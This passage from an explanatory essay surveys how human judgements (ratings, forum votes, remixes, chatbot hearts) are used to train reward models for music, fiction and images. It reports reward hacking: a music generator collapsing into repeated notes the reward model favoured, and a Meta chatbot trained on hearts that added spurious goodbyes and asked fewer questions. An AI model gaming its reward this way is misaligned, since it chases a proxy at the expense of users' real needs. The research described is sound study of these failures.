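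Some of the early trouble came from OpenAI's code, which gave a fixed reward of −1 to any text without a full stop near the start. That rule is sensible for English prose, but ABC notation rarely uses full stops. Every tune therefore got −1, and the generator could learn nothing until Branwen found the rule and removed it.

The generator kept finding junk that the reward model scored highly. Given enough steps, a run would collapse into a single pattern, typically one note or a short figure repeated to the end of the piece. Branwen marked such tunes as losers and retrained, but the next run would collapse into a slightly different repetition. He also wrote a long blacklist of bad patterns, which didn't help. He had loosened the KL penalty because he thought it was too strict for music. When he restored it, runs stayed steady for a long stretch but still collapsed suddenly. By the end of the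 project, a run took up to a day and usually produced just one new kind of junk to rate.

For the last run he stopped training before he expected the model to collapse, then compared its tunes with those of the original model. The script shuffled the order and hid which model had made each tune, and he listened to each for 20 seconds. He preferred the trained model's tunes in 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44%, although his own write-up gives about 46%. If the two models were equally good, a result this low or lower would occur about one time in twenty, so the test doesn't show that training made the tunes worse. It does make a large improvement very unlikely. The two sets came from slightly different sampling settings, which makes the comparison a little less reliable, but in most ways the test favoured the trained model, because the listener was the person whose taste it had been trained on.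 He noticed a difference at once, however, when he removed stray spaces from the training data.

Branwen's main explanation is that he had too few ratings for the reward model to learn his taste. He also suspected that he had compared the wrong things. His pairs were unrelated tunes, whereas OpenAI's raters compared continuations of the same opening. Unrelated tunes differ in many ways, so one rating doesn't show which difference mattered. He likens comparing continuations to studying twins instead of strangers, which takes far fewer people to answer the same question. He also worried about the script's automatic ratings, which failed any tune that wouldn't play or that matched the blacklist. They brought the total to 25,508, so about 70% of the ratings concerned broken notation and obvious junk, and the model may have become good at detecting whether a tune would play.

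He later took OpenAI's better results on summaries in 2020 as support for the first explanation, since larger models learn more from each rating. He guessed that music might need one to ten million ratings, which only a crowd could supply. By 2023 he would no longer have started with reinforcement learning. Looking back at a parallel attempt with poetry, he proposed first fine-tuning a much stronger language model on a small collection of good poems. If that failed, he would label poems by quality and ask the model for one with the top label.

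### Music from many listeners

For *MusicRL*, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind put the text-to-music model MusicLM on a public website, which gave them the crowd of raters that Branwen lacked. A user typed a description, got two 20-second clips, and could award a trophy to one of them. The site gave no instructions on what to listen for, because the researchers wanted people's overall taste. They kept only the choices of users who had played both clips, which left 300,000 pairs.

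The researchers' reward model, trained on forty times as much data as Branwen had, predicted users' choices 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did no better than chance unless its training started from MusicLM's weights. The researchers then judged 156 of the pairs themselves and also matched the users' choices 60% of the time. They took this as a sign that music is subjective and that the reward model did about as well as people.

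The second conclusion is too generous, because agreement between two people can understate how often a model could match one person's choice. If two people drawn from the same public agree 60% of the time, a model that always picked the majority's choice could match a single user up to about 72% of the time. (This bound assumes that listeners split 72 to 28 on every pair they compare.) The figure is rough, since 156 pairs is a small sample and the researchers may not have resembled the users. But it leaves room for a reward model that predicts the public's taste much better than theirs did.

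Even so, training against it worked. The researchers used three reward signals. One measured how well the music fitted the description. Another predicted acoustic quality, based on ratings from people who were told to ignore the music and listen for defects in the sound. The third was the reward model of users' choices. Experienced listeners then compared the trained models with the original on 101 prompts, with three listeners per comparison.

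| Trained on | Share preferring it to the original, ties left out | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original MusicLM | – | 3.07 |
| Fit and sound quality | 83% | 3.54 |
| Users' choices | 74% | 3.54 |
| Fit and sound quality, then users' choices | 87% | 3.82 |

Training on users' choices alone did no better than training on the two narrower signals, fit to the description and sound quality. But a model trained on all three beat one trained on just those two 66% of the time. It is hard to say what the choices added. Users preferred the clip that better fitted the description only 51.6% of the time, and the clip with better sound 53.3%. When the reward model was given only three to five seconds of each clip, its accuracy in predicting users' choices fell from 60% to 56%. A few seconds are enough to judge whether a recording is clean, so users must have been responding to something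 that takes longer to hear, which Cideron and colleagues call musicality.

DeepMind's reward model helped even though it was right only 60% of the time, while Branwen's apparently did nothing. This is partly because errors in both directions tend to average out over thousands of clips, whereas a generator can learn to exploit a consistent error, such as scoring repetition too highly. The DeepMind team also stopped early. They reported that the generator began to over-optimise the users' reward in under 2,000 steps, so after listening to the music and checking the scores, they chose the version from step 2,000, or step 1,000 for the combined model. Branwen also stopped his last run early, so early stopping can't fully explain the difference. His reward model started from a far smaller generator.

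*Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025), a survey, calls DeepMind's collection the largest known set of preferences about generated music. The collection is private, so researchers elsewhere have to pool public data. Kim and colleagues trained their reward model, TuneJury, on 17,554 pairs from four sources: votes on a public comparison site, two sets of crowdworkers' choices, and ratings of whole songs by professional musicians. Large pretrained networks turn the sound and the description into numbers, and a small network with 2.8 million parameters turns those into a score. Only the small network is trained, which takes a few minutes on one graphics card.

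On 2,035 pairs it hadn't seen, TuneJury picked the preferred clip 70.9% of the time, but its accuracy varied widely between datasets. It scored 67.4% on the largest set of crowdworkers' choices and 90.8% on the musicians' ratings. Kim and colleagues had built the musicians' pairs from individual ratings and kept only those at least half a point apart, which removed the hard cases. Because accuracy depends on how hard the pairs are, these figures don't show that TuneJury predicts taste better than DeepMind's model, which scored 60%. The gap between TuneJury's scores for two clips is more informative. It was right 46% of the time when the scores were nearly equal, which is no better than chance, and 97% of the time when they were very far apart. A developer can therefore rely on TuneJury when the gap is wide and ask people to judge the pairs where it is narrow.

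TuneJury is weaker on music unlike its training data. In one test set, listeners ranked real recordings first for musicality, but TuneJury ranked them third of five, behind two AI systems. Nearly all its training pairs compared one AI system's music with another's, so it had little chance to learn how listeners judge real recordings. Its agreement with listeners also fell to about 54% on votes from February and March 2026, when new generators had arrived. Adjusting the score for each new generator, using about a hundred fresh votes, recovered about five points.

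Kim and colleagues also used TuneJury to train a small generator. They generated 900 clips, kept the 90 that TuneJury scored highest, and trained the generator to imitate those. At the strongest setting, the average score rose from −0.26 to 0.15 and the music moved further from a reference collection of real tracks. When they repeated the cycle at a gentler setting, the score fell, and by the third round it was below where it started. They argue that the drift away from real music is evidence that TuneJury's score reflects genuine preferences, since random noise wouldn't produce it. That inference seems wrong to me, because training on a loudness score would also raise the score and make the music drift just as steadily. Only listeners could settle whether the clips got better, and the reported gains are in TuneJury's own scores and other automatic measures.

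Pooling sources creates another problem, because the raters were not all answering the same question. One set of ratings came from *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (2025), which asked crowdworkers separately which of two clips had the better sound and which was the better music. The two answers matched in only 61% of pairs. A single score has to combine such conflicting answers, and here the mix of datasets determines how much each one counts.

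### Fiction

Branwen tried poetry before music but soon gave it up because poems took too long to rate and failed in different ways, often by making no sense. A reward model would have needed some knowledge of the world to identify why raters preferred one poem to another, and choices between pairs of poems don't provide that knowledge on their own.

Edits provide closely matched pairs, which Branwen's tunes lacked, because the versions before and after are nearly the same text. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained a reward model on professional writers' edits of machine-written paragraphs. They then had a language model produce several revisions of a draft and used the reward model to choose among them. Nine experienced writers preferred the reward model's choice 66% of the time, and 72% of the time when its scores for the two texts differed by more than a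 point. The experiment did not train the generator, so the result supports using edits as a source of judgement but does not show what long training against them would do.

Rubrics divide the verdict differently, into specific criteria. This allows some of the rule-based checking that seemed impossible for art, since "the ending follows from the opening" is easier to judge than "this is good". Wang and colleagues improved a model's creative writing by rewarding it for the raters' own reasons, which also suggests that specific criteria help, though they measured the gain with a benchmark score rather than readers' choices. A rubric can fail in the same way as Branwen's blacklist, because it covers only the faults its writer thought of, and a generator optimized against it will produce others.

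### Whether reinforcement learning is needed

The argument for reinforcement learning in the arts is that a piece can go wrong as a whole even when every step looks reasonable. Repetition is the clearest example, since each repeated note is likely to follow the last. A score for the finished tune can penalise repetition directly, and DeepMind's listening tests are good evidence that training on such a score can work.

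The sceptics accept that human judgement helps but doubt that reinforcement learning is a good way to use it. If a reader can point to the phrase that spoils a story, training could directly make that phrase less likely. Converting the complaint into a rating of the whole story discards that information, and training then has to identify the faulty phrase by trial and error. Branwen objected for a different reason. The reward model is a network that developers can inspect, so they can calculate which changes to a piece would raise its score instead of relying on a generator to produce them by chance.

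Versions of his alternatives now exist in music. Kim and colleagues raised TuneJury's score by adjusting the random noise from which each clip starts, without changing the two generators they tested. With the weaker generator, the score rose on all 100 prompts, and the clips moved closer to real music and to their descriptions. With the stronger one, it rose on 19 of 30 prompts, and the other two measures got slightly worse. In *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (2026), most of the same team tried something close to his quality labels. They showed a generator each clip's score during training, then asked it for a high score afterwards. This helped, but training the generator to imitate the best tenth of its own clips helped most. A final stage of preference tuning made no measurable difference, but this is little evidence about taste because, according to the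 paper, the winning and losing clips in that stage were chosen by how well they fitted the description.

Training by imitation alone has worked well in fiction too. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and a language model to write in the style of well-known authors, and had readers compare the passages blind. Expert readers strongly preferred the human writing when the model had only instructions and examples, but preferred the model's after it was trained on an author's complete works. That training used no ratings, although choosing a celebrated author is itself a judgement of quality.

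No one has yet trained the same generator on the same human judgements both by reinforcement learning and by simple selection and imitation, then had listeners or readers compare the results blind. DeepMind used reinforcement learning for all its trained models, which it compared with each other and with the original. The evidence so far supports using human judgement, but not any particular way of using it.

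### Time, expertise and agreement

A viewer can take in two pictures at a glance, but hearing even the openings of two tunes takes at least 20 seconds. Reading two stories of a thousand words each takes about eight minutes at an ordinary speed. At that rate, Branwen's 7,429 pairs would have taken him nearly a thousand hours instead of forty. A reader judging whether an ending works also can't save time as he did, by sampling the first few lines. This is probably the main reason picture datasets run to a million comparisons while work on fiction relies more on edits and rubrics, which provide more information per reading.

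Expertise seems to matter less for music than expected, at least in clear cases. When Kim and colleagues left professional musicians' ratings out of the training data, TuneJury learned almost entirely from crowdworkers but still agreed with the musicians on 81.5% of their pairs. Experts are harder to replace in fiction because, although anyone can say which story they liked, the quality of an edit depends on the editor's skill.

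Agreement between raters can differ widely even between two studies of the same art, so the arts can't be neatly ranked by it. For music, DeepMind found 60% agreement, well below what Ma and colleagues found. How similar the paired works are and what the raters are asked probably matter at least as much as the art.

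## What votes, remixes and other online traces reveal

People have already judged far more stories, pictures and answers online than any developer could pay them to judge. They upvote stories, accept answers, undo bad edits and reuse one another's images, and websites record these actions. Archived traces are records of this kind that a developer collects later.

Unlike a paid rater, the person who left a trace wasn't answering a developer's question. A reader may upvote a story because it was funny, or to encourage a beginner, and probably never compared it with the story a developer later pairs it with. A reader who didn't vote may have disliked the story or never seen it.

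Most works in an archive were also not made by the generator, whereas users of a live product react to the generator's own output. People rarely post a tune that collapses into one repeated note, so a reward model trained on posted tunes isn't trained to give such tunes low scores.

A model trained on online votes can do worse than chance at predicting which AI-written answers people prefer. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on votes from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and then asked people to compare AI-written answers to difficult questions. The model agreed with the majority of judges only 38.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the comparison was between GPT-4 and the weaker ChatGPT, people preferred GPT-4's answer in 94% of pairs, and the model agreed with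 the judges in only 28%. A result so far below chance means that the model had learned something from the votes that led it to favour the AI answers people liked less. Rosset and colleagues suspect differences in style, noise in the votes and a lack of irrelevant answers in the archive. Agreement rose to 66.8% when they also trained the model on pairs they had constructed, such as an AI answer based on relevant sources and one based on irrelevant sources.

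### From votes to comparisons

A developer usually takes two works posted in response to the same prompt and counts the one with more votes as the winner. The reward model then trains on that pair as it would on a paid rater's choice.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, built about 8.3 million such pairs from public data. For 5.8 million of them they used StackExchange, where they gave each answer a score:

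score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked the question accepted the answer

An answer's score grows with the logarithm of its upvotes, so a one-vote lead counts for less as the totals rise. Answers with 3 and 4 upvotes both score 2, so they can't form a pair, but an answer with 7 scores 3 and ranks above both. Another 1.1 million pairs came from Reddit, where the comment with more upvotes ranked higher. The last 1.4 million came from Wikipedia's edit history. When an editor had undone suspected vandalism, the restored text ranked above the text it replaced.

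Recording only the winner discards the size of the lead. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, give the example of a Reddit post about cutting the sugar in recipes, where four comments had 101, 15, 14 and 9 votes. The usual method treats 15 against 14 as just as decisive as 101 against 9. Their method instead estimates the probability that people prefer the first comment as

(v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

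where v₁ and v₂ are the two vote counts. With c set to 1, each comment in effect starts with one extra vote. The estimate is 0.91 for 101 against 9 and 0.52 for 15 against 14. Training then aims at these probabilities instead of at certainty, so the ideal gap between the two scores is 2.3 for the lopsided pair and 0.06 for the close one. This removes a fault of direct preference optimisation, which otherwise keeps widening every gap.

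Cho and colleagues used a language model to judge their trained models' outputs against the starting model's. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the graded version beat the starting model in 52% of comparisons, and ordinary direct preference optimisation did so in 42%. For a smaller model, the difference between the two methods was within the margin of error.

The formula treats 110 votes as 110 people choosing between two comments, but most of them may have seen only one. If eleven times as many people read the first comment as the second, the votes would split about 101 to 9 even if the comments were equally good.

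### Correcting for exposure

Suppose 10,000 people see image A and reuse it 200 times, while 1,000 people see image B and reuse it 50 times. A has four times as many reuses, but B's reuse rate is two and a half times as high (5% versus 2%). Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in rates, because with this many viewers A's rate is uncertain by about 0.3 percentage points and B's by about 1.4.

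Dividing by views still gives a fair comparison only if the two audiences were alike. Suppose the website showed A to 1,000 of its maker's followers, who reused it 50 times, and then to 9,000 strangers, who reused it 150 times. It showed B only to 1,000 of its maker's followers, who also reused it 50 times. Followers reused both images at the same 5% rate, but A's overall rate is 2% because it also reached strangers. This will often happen on a website that promotes whatever does well early on.

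Many public archives don't include view counts. Reddit's public data gives each post's votes and posting time, so researchers have used time as a rough substitute for views. They keep a pair of posts only if the later one got more votes. For example, suppose story A goes up at nine in the morning and gets 100 votes, and story B goes up at noon and gets 60. A's lead might come from three more hours of readers, so they drop the pair. If B had got 160 votes, they would keep the pair, because B would have collected more votes in less time.

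The rule accounts only for time, so a later story may still have had more readers, perhaps because the thread became popular that afternoon or because its author was well known. The rule also means that the first story posted under a prompt can appear only as a loser, and the last only as a winner. If people who post first tend to write in a hurry, the reward model will learn to give lower scores to signs of hurried writing, whether or not readers minded them.

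In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) used upvotes to compare stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where one person posts a premise and others reply with stories. They kept stories with at least ten upvotes and dropped pairs whose vote counts differed by less than 25%. The story with more upvotes was the longer one in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training, all from before 2023, and 2,480 newer pairs for testing.

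To check the filters, they trained a model with 1 billion parameters on looser versions of the data. Without the timing rule, its accuracy on the test pairs levelled off at 65%, even with 395,000 training pairs. With the timing rule but no balancing for length, accuracy levelled off at 70% on 1.03 million pairs, and the model was strongly biased towards longer stories. The final set gave better results than either, though it was far smaller. This is good evidence that the filters matter, but the test pairs had passed through the same filters, so the similarity between training and test data may explain part of the gain.

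The best reward models trained on the full set matched the votes 78% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose language model tested without special training, matched them 73% of the time, and small open models 56% to 60%. Training a model to write out its reasons before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72%, adding to doubts that written reasoning helps with matters of taste. *EnGRICH* (2026) still tests on the same 2,480 comparisons.

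The votes reflect a particular readership. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that winning stories often had a twist, a clever punchline or surprising humour, while losing stories felt dry or were hard to follow. A quiet story in which little happens might do badly with these voters but well in a literary magazine.

They also tested the reward model on machine-written stories. Two language models wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, the reward model ranked them, and 46 crowdworkers compared the top-ranked story with the bottom-ranked one. The researchers report that the crowdworkers tended to agree with the model's ranking. This partly addresses the concern raised by Rosset's result, because the reward model had learned from human writing and was still useful for judging AI writing. But the best and worst of 64 stories are about the easiest pair to tell apart, and training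 a generator also requires distinguishing between stories of similar quality.

### Pictures that people reuse

Picsart, an online image editor, has records that Reddit doesn't make public. Its users can generate pictures, share them and remix one another's by using them as starting points for new edits. A remix takes more effort than a vote, and it shows that the person found some use for the picture. In *Social Reward*, Isajanyan, Shatveryan and colleagues (2024) used remixes by about 1.5 million users to build a dataset of 1.7 million generated images and 3 million pairs.

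The Picsart researchers corrected for exposure more directly than the Reddit researchers could. The winners were the 1% of generated images with the most remixes over ten months, plus any image remixed by one of 174 influential users. The losers came from the same prompts and had no remixes. Since an image may have no remixes because nobody saw it, the researchers required each loser to have a minimum number of views. They set that minimum at the number of views by which 99% of remixed images had received their first remix. All the images appeared under Picsart's own profile, so differences in the makers' followings did not affect the counts.

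Their reward model picked the popular image in 69.7% of test pairs. They also tested several existing scorers on the same pairs, including PickScore, the reward model trained on Pick-a-Pic's choices, and HPS v2, which, like ImageReward, learned from paid annotators. The others included CLIP, which measures how well a picture fits its description, and an aesthetic score from LAION, a non-profit that publishes image datasets.

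| Scorer | Accuracy at predicting reuse | Prompts on which the retrained generator scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Social Reward | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| PickScore | 62.6% | 67.8% |
| ImageReward | 60.5% | 70.6% |
| HPS v2 | 59.4% | 71.4% |
| LAION aesthetic score | 55.3% | 71.2% |
| CLIP | 51.9% | 43.8% |

Only Social Reward was trained on remixes, so its lead doesn't show that it evaluates pictures better. The gap does suggest that reuse differs from preference. A plain background or a single flower is easy to build on, while a striking finished picture may leave an editor nothing to add. Backgrounds, flowers, interiors and fashion were more common in Picsart prompts than in those from the other datasets. The pairs also set the most reused images against images nobody used. That contrast should be easy, so accuracy on two ordinary images would probably be lower than 69.7%.

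The most active 10% of users made about 40% of the remixes, while the least active half made about 30%. Data from a website therefore gives the most active users the most weight, whereas paid raters usually judge a set number of pairs.

The last column of the table comes from a training experiment. The researchers scored a million generated images and kept the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones for each prompt, adding a special marker to the captions of the low-scoring ones. They then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public image generator, on both groups. When generating new images, they steered the model away from what it had learned to associate with the marker. On general prompts, its images usually scored higher than the original model's on every measure except fit to the description.

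The remixes alone may not explain this improvement. Half of the 330,000 training images came from a LAION set of 625,000 pictures, the same size as the set LAION published of the images its aesthetic scorer rated highest. Training only on those pictures might also have improved several of the measures. The researchers compared their result with the generator before any of this training, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. It also relied on automatic scores. In a separate test, popular Picsart creators compared images chosen by Social Reward and by PickScore, and more often expected Social Reward's to be popular on the site. Those may not be the images the creators themselves liked more.

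LAION, too, used an online archive, training its aesthetic scorer partly on about 250,000 photographs from DPChallenge, a contest site where members rate one another's entries from 1 to 10. Those members were deliberately judging quality, but for the contest and not to train a machine. Isajanyan and colleagues tested the score on people's choices between pictures, most of them machine-made. It matched those choices 56.8% of the time on Pick-a-Pic, 57.4% on ImageReward's data and 72.6% on the data behind HPS v2. The HPS v2 pictures came from nine generators, with some real photographs, while ImageReward's all came from Stable Diffusion. Wider differences in quality probably made the HPS v2 pairs easier. When two pictures are similarly polished, contest marks are of little help in predicting which one people will choose.

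### Forum votes as a first stage of training

Askell and colleagues wanted a reward model to learn from votes first so that it would need fewer paid judgements later. They trained models on their 8.3 million pairs, then on small datasets for other tasks, such as predicting which summary people preferred or which action was morally acceptable. With 500 pairs from the new task, the earlier training helped models with more than about a billion parameters and did little for smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped large models, but less.

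Two findings by Askell and colleagues suggest that the lessons from votes were partly the wrong ones. First, earlier training only to predict the winner helped a little when the new dataset was tiny, but as it grew, the results became worse than with no earlier training. The earlier training helped consistently only when the model also learned to imitate the winning text. They suspected that predicting winners alone had taught the model trivial cues, such as length. Second, they replaced each comparison with two simpler ones, which taught the model to label the winner "good" and the loser "bad" but not to rank works on a scale. After this coarser training, models scored about 5 points higher with 500 new pairs and 2 points higher with 5,000. They thought this was because a detailed ranking learned from one set of votes has to be unlearned when the next set of people ranks things differently.

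In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether far more votes would help. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. The table shows how often each version picked the right answer on three tests, with ArmoRM, an existing reward model of similar size, for comparison.

| Training data | People's choices between chatbot replies | Correct over incorrect answers | RewardBench, a mixed test |
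|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 77.0% |
| StackExchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 84.4% |
| StackExchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 83.3% |
| ArmoRM | 60.2% | 64.3% | 89.8% |

StackExchange did best of the three forums on every test, which the researchers attribute to its stricter moderation. More surprisingly, a model trained only on votes on mathematical answers predicted people's choices between chatbot replies as well as one trained on the whole site. The researchers conclude that human preferences transfer between subjects. But what transferred may be narrower, such as a liking for clear, complete answers, since little in a mathematics forum could teach a model why one story is more moving than another.

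They then trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million StackExchange pairs. On tests where one answer contained a planted error or wandered off the subject, every model made steadily fewer mistakes as the number of pairs grew. On tests with a factually correct answer, the largest model improved throughout, while the smallest didn't improve on any. But on tests of subjective preference, more pairs brought no clear improvement for any model, and results sometimes got worse. This held whether the preferences came from the public, trained annotators or GPT-4.

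They attribute this to style. At the start of training, the model picked the winner in 82% of pairs where the longer answer had won, but only 57% where the shorter had won, so it was mostly choosing the longer answer. With more data, it improved on the second group without getting worse on the first, so it was relying less on length. The public and GPT-4 still preferred long or heavily formatted replies, so the model came to disagree with them more.

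This explanation covers only part of the result. When Wang and colleagues corrected for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one on the public's and the trained annotators' judgements, but adding data still didn't help, which they call an open question. Noise in people's choices doesn't fully explain it either. A 7-billion model trained on about 800,000 pairs from ordinary preference datasets reached 65.5% on the public's choices, against 62.8% for one trained on the same number of StackExchange pairs, so those choices contain some regularity that models don't learn from StackExchange votes. The simplest reading is that people on StackExchange vote mainly on whether an answer is right and useful, and a model trained on more of their votes learns more about that.

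The size of a vote lead made little difference to how well models predicted people's choices. Models trained on pairs one or two votes apart predicted correctly 63.1% of the time, and models trained on leads of eleven or more did so 62.5% of the time. On RewardBench, though, the models trained on narrow leads scored lower, at 79.9% against 85.2%. Narrow leads may still carry real information, or wide leads may owe more to exposure. If wide leads do owe more to exposure, a method that gives them more weight would gain less than it seems to.

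Wang and colleagues also asked whether votes that conflict with a reward model are just noise. They used an existing reward model to find pairs where it scored the answer with fewer votes higher, then trained a new model on those pairs alone. The new model predicted people's choices about 38% of the time, or nearly 62% if its predictions were reversed. They take this as a reason to treat the conflicting votes as genuine preferences. But the result can't show whether the votes meant anything. Even if every vote were random, selecting the pairs where the votes disagreed with the reward model would still produce a dataset that taught a new model to reverse the reward model's rankings.

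Training on the 15 million vote pairs was useful as a first stage before training on paid comparisons. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy in predicting the public's choices, after correcting for style, from 63.3% to 64.9% when about 7,000 paid comparisons followed, but only from 66.2% to 66.8% when 800,000 followed. The researchers also trained two versions of a language model, one against a reward model that had first learned from votes and one against a reward model that had not. On their own creative-writing test, the first version scored 78.1 and the second 73.5. The scoring method uses a language model as the judge, so human readers' opinions of the writing are unknown.

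### When popularity feeds on itself

None of these corrections deals with people copying one another. Most websites show the votes so far, and many put the most popular work at the top. A story that gets a few lucky votes in its first hour may then collect hundreds more.

In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts measured how much seeing other people's choices affects what people choose. Their experiment, Music Lab, let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them and download any they liked. Some people saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers assigned each of the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with no downloads, and nobody could see the download counts from another world.

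The eight worlds ended up with different charts, so popularity didn't depend only on the songs. The song "Lockdown", an example Watts later gave, came 26th among people who chose without seeing any counts, but first in one world and 40th in another. Hits were also bigger when people could see the counts. Both effects grew in a second version of the experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid.

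Quality still mattered, since songs that people liked when choosing alone rarely did badly and songs they disliked rarely did well. The popularity of the songs in between varied most from world to world. In a later experiment, Salganik and Watts inverted the chart, so that new visitors saw the least popular songs as the most popular. Many of the falsely promoted songs became more popular, but the very best songs eventually recovered.

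A developer can't, by contrast, rerun Reddit to see which stories would have won with different early votes. Collecting more votes on the same story doesn't help, because the later voters have all seen the result of the same early luck. If that luck has nothing to do with the writing, it will favour good and bad stories alike, so adding more stories helps because much of the effect cancels out over thousands of pairs. The effect of features that regularly attract early votes, such as a joke in the first line or a story short enough to finish quickly, doesn't cancel out, and a reward model will treat those features as quality.

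This is another reason to build pairs from extremes, as Isajanyan and colleagues did with the top 1% of images and those nobody used. The drawback is that a reward model trained on hits and failures learns little about the work in between, which is most of what an already competent generator will produce during training.

### Why behaviour alone does not settle what people want

A developer who could remove every effect of exposure and copying would have a perfect record of what people choose, but might still not know what they want. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued this in 2018, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their argument goes like this:

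1. An observer sees only a person's behaviour, meaning what the person does in each situation.
2. Behaviour comes from two things that the observer can't see. One is what the person wants. The other is how they turn wants into choices, including every mistake they make on the way.
3. Many different combinations of the two produce exactly the same behaviour.
4. Preferring the simplest combination doesn't single out the right one.
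5. So working out what someone wants requires assumptions about their mistakes, and observing their behaviour can't supply them.

Suppose a woman always reuses the brighter of two pictures. She may like bright pictures and choose the one she prefers, dislike them and reliably choose the one she likes least, or have no preference and choose the brighter one out of habit. Observing more of these choices can't show which explanation is right, because all three predict the same choices.

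Let R be what a person wants and p the process that turns wants into behaviour, so that the behaviour is p(R). Suppose instead that the person wants the opposite, −R, and uses a process −p that treats any set of wants as p would treat its opposite. The behaviour is then (−p)(−R) = p(R), the same as before.

The argument depends mostly on the step about simplicity, because scientists routinely reject contrived theories that fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. Reversing both parts adds only a few instructions, so the reversed explanation is almost as simple as the original. An explanation in which the person wants exactly what they do and never makes a mistake is also about as short as any explanation can be. A realistic account of someone with particular tastes and weaknesses will probably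 be longer.

One reply is that people infer each other's wishes all day and mostly get them right. To do this they seem to need only modest assumptions, namely that people usually choose what they like and make fewer mistakes when they like one option much more than the other. The Bradley–Terry formula makes both assumptions, and either one rules out the woman who always picks what she likes least. This reply is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that such assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the behaviour. But modest assumptions may not be enough for the cases that developers care about.

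In obvious cases, votes probably do show what people like. Few people would doubt that a story with 500 votes pleased more of its readers than one that as many people saw but nobody voted for. Choices are harder to interpret when people copy each other. If someone downloads a song because a thousand others did, a developer might call that a mistake and correct for it. But the person may have wanted a song that friends would also know, in which case the download was exactly what they wanted. The Music Lab experiment can show how people choose when they don't see the download counts, but not whether a generator should learn from those choices.

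## Learning from users of a deployed system

A company that has released a generator can observe how people react to its outputs. Users want a working program, a birthday poem or companionship, and their reactions are a by-product of using the generator. Unlike most votes in an archive, these reactions concern the generator's own output. They also keep arriving after every update, so the developer doesn't have to assemble another panel of raters.

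A reaction is explicit if the user intends to express an opinion, and implicit if the developer has to infer the opinion from what the user did. The table lists reactions from most explicit to most implicit.

| Reaction | Usual interpretation | A cause other than quality |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | The user liked or disliked the reply | The reply agreed with the user |
| Heart or similar emoji | The reply pleased the user | The user was saying goodbye |
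| Copying, keeping or editing an output | It was good enough to use | The user was in a hurry and didn't check it |
| Asking for another version | The first version was poor | The user was curious to see more |
| Follow-up message asking for changes | The reply missed the point | The user had only just worked out what they wanted |
| Long session | The user was enjoying it | The task needed many attempts |
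| Return visits | The system was worth coming back to | Habit |

Explicit reactions are rare. On Meta's chatbot, about one message in a thousand gets a heart. Follow-up messages are much more common. Jin's team at Meta had a language model sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, and found that about 26.5% refined the request or commented on the reply, while only 1.25% expressed praise.

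### From hearts to rewards

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot to earn more heart reactions from users. The team first checked whether hearts were related to longer-term satisfaction. If the share of replies that a new user hearted on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. But people who already like a chatbot may both give hearts and come back, so the correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts would make users return.

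Han and colleagues next trained a reward model on a million replies, each with up to ten preceding turns of conversation. Each reply was labelled 1 if the user had given it a heart and 0 if not, so training didn't require pairs of replies. If p is the model's estimated probability of a heart, the loss is −log p for a reply that got one and −log(1 − p) for a reply that didn't. Because hearts are rare, they raised the share of replies with hearts in the training data to 10%, about a hundred times the natural rate. An estimate of 10% therefore means roughly 0.1% in real use, though the ranking of replies is unaffected. The zeros are harder to interpret, since they include both replies that annoyed the user and replies that the user liked but didn't give a heart.

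To check the reward model, they used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes Meta had observed in live tests in how often users gave hearts. This is good evidence that the model can predict which of two chatbots will get more hearts overall, but weaker evidence that it can pick the better of two replies to the same message, which training requires.

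They then trained a 70-billion-parameter generator on rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7), safety (weighted 0.3) and hearts (with a weight that varied). The generator produced four replies to each prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty to limit how far it moved. Meta then randomly assigned users to three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
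|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means going from about 1,000 hearts per million replies to 1,280. The smaller increase is less certain, with a plausible range from under 1% to almost 19%.

The trained versions wrote more cheerfully and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the one with the highest weight sometimes answered gibberish with repeated goodbyes. Users often give a heart as they leave, so in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to have one. The reward model learned this correlation, and training produced farewells even when users weren't leaving.

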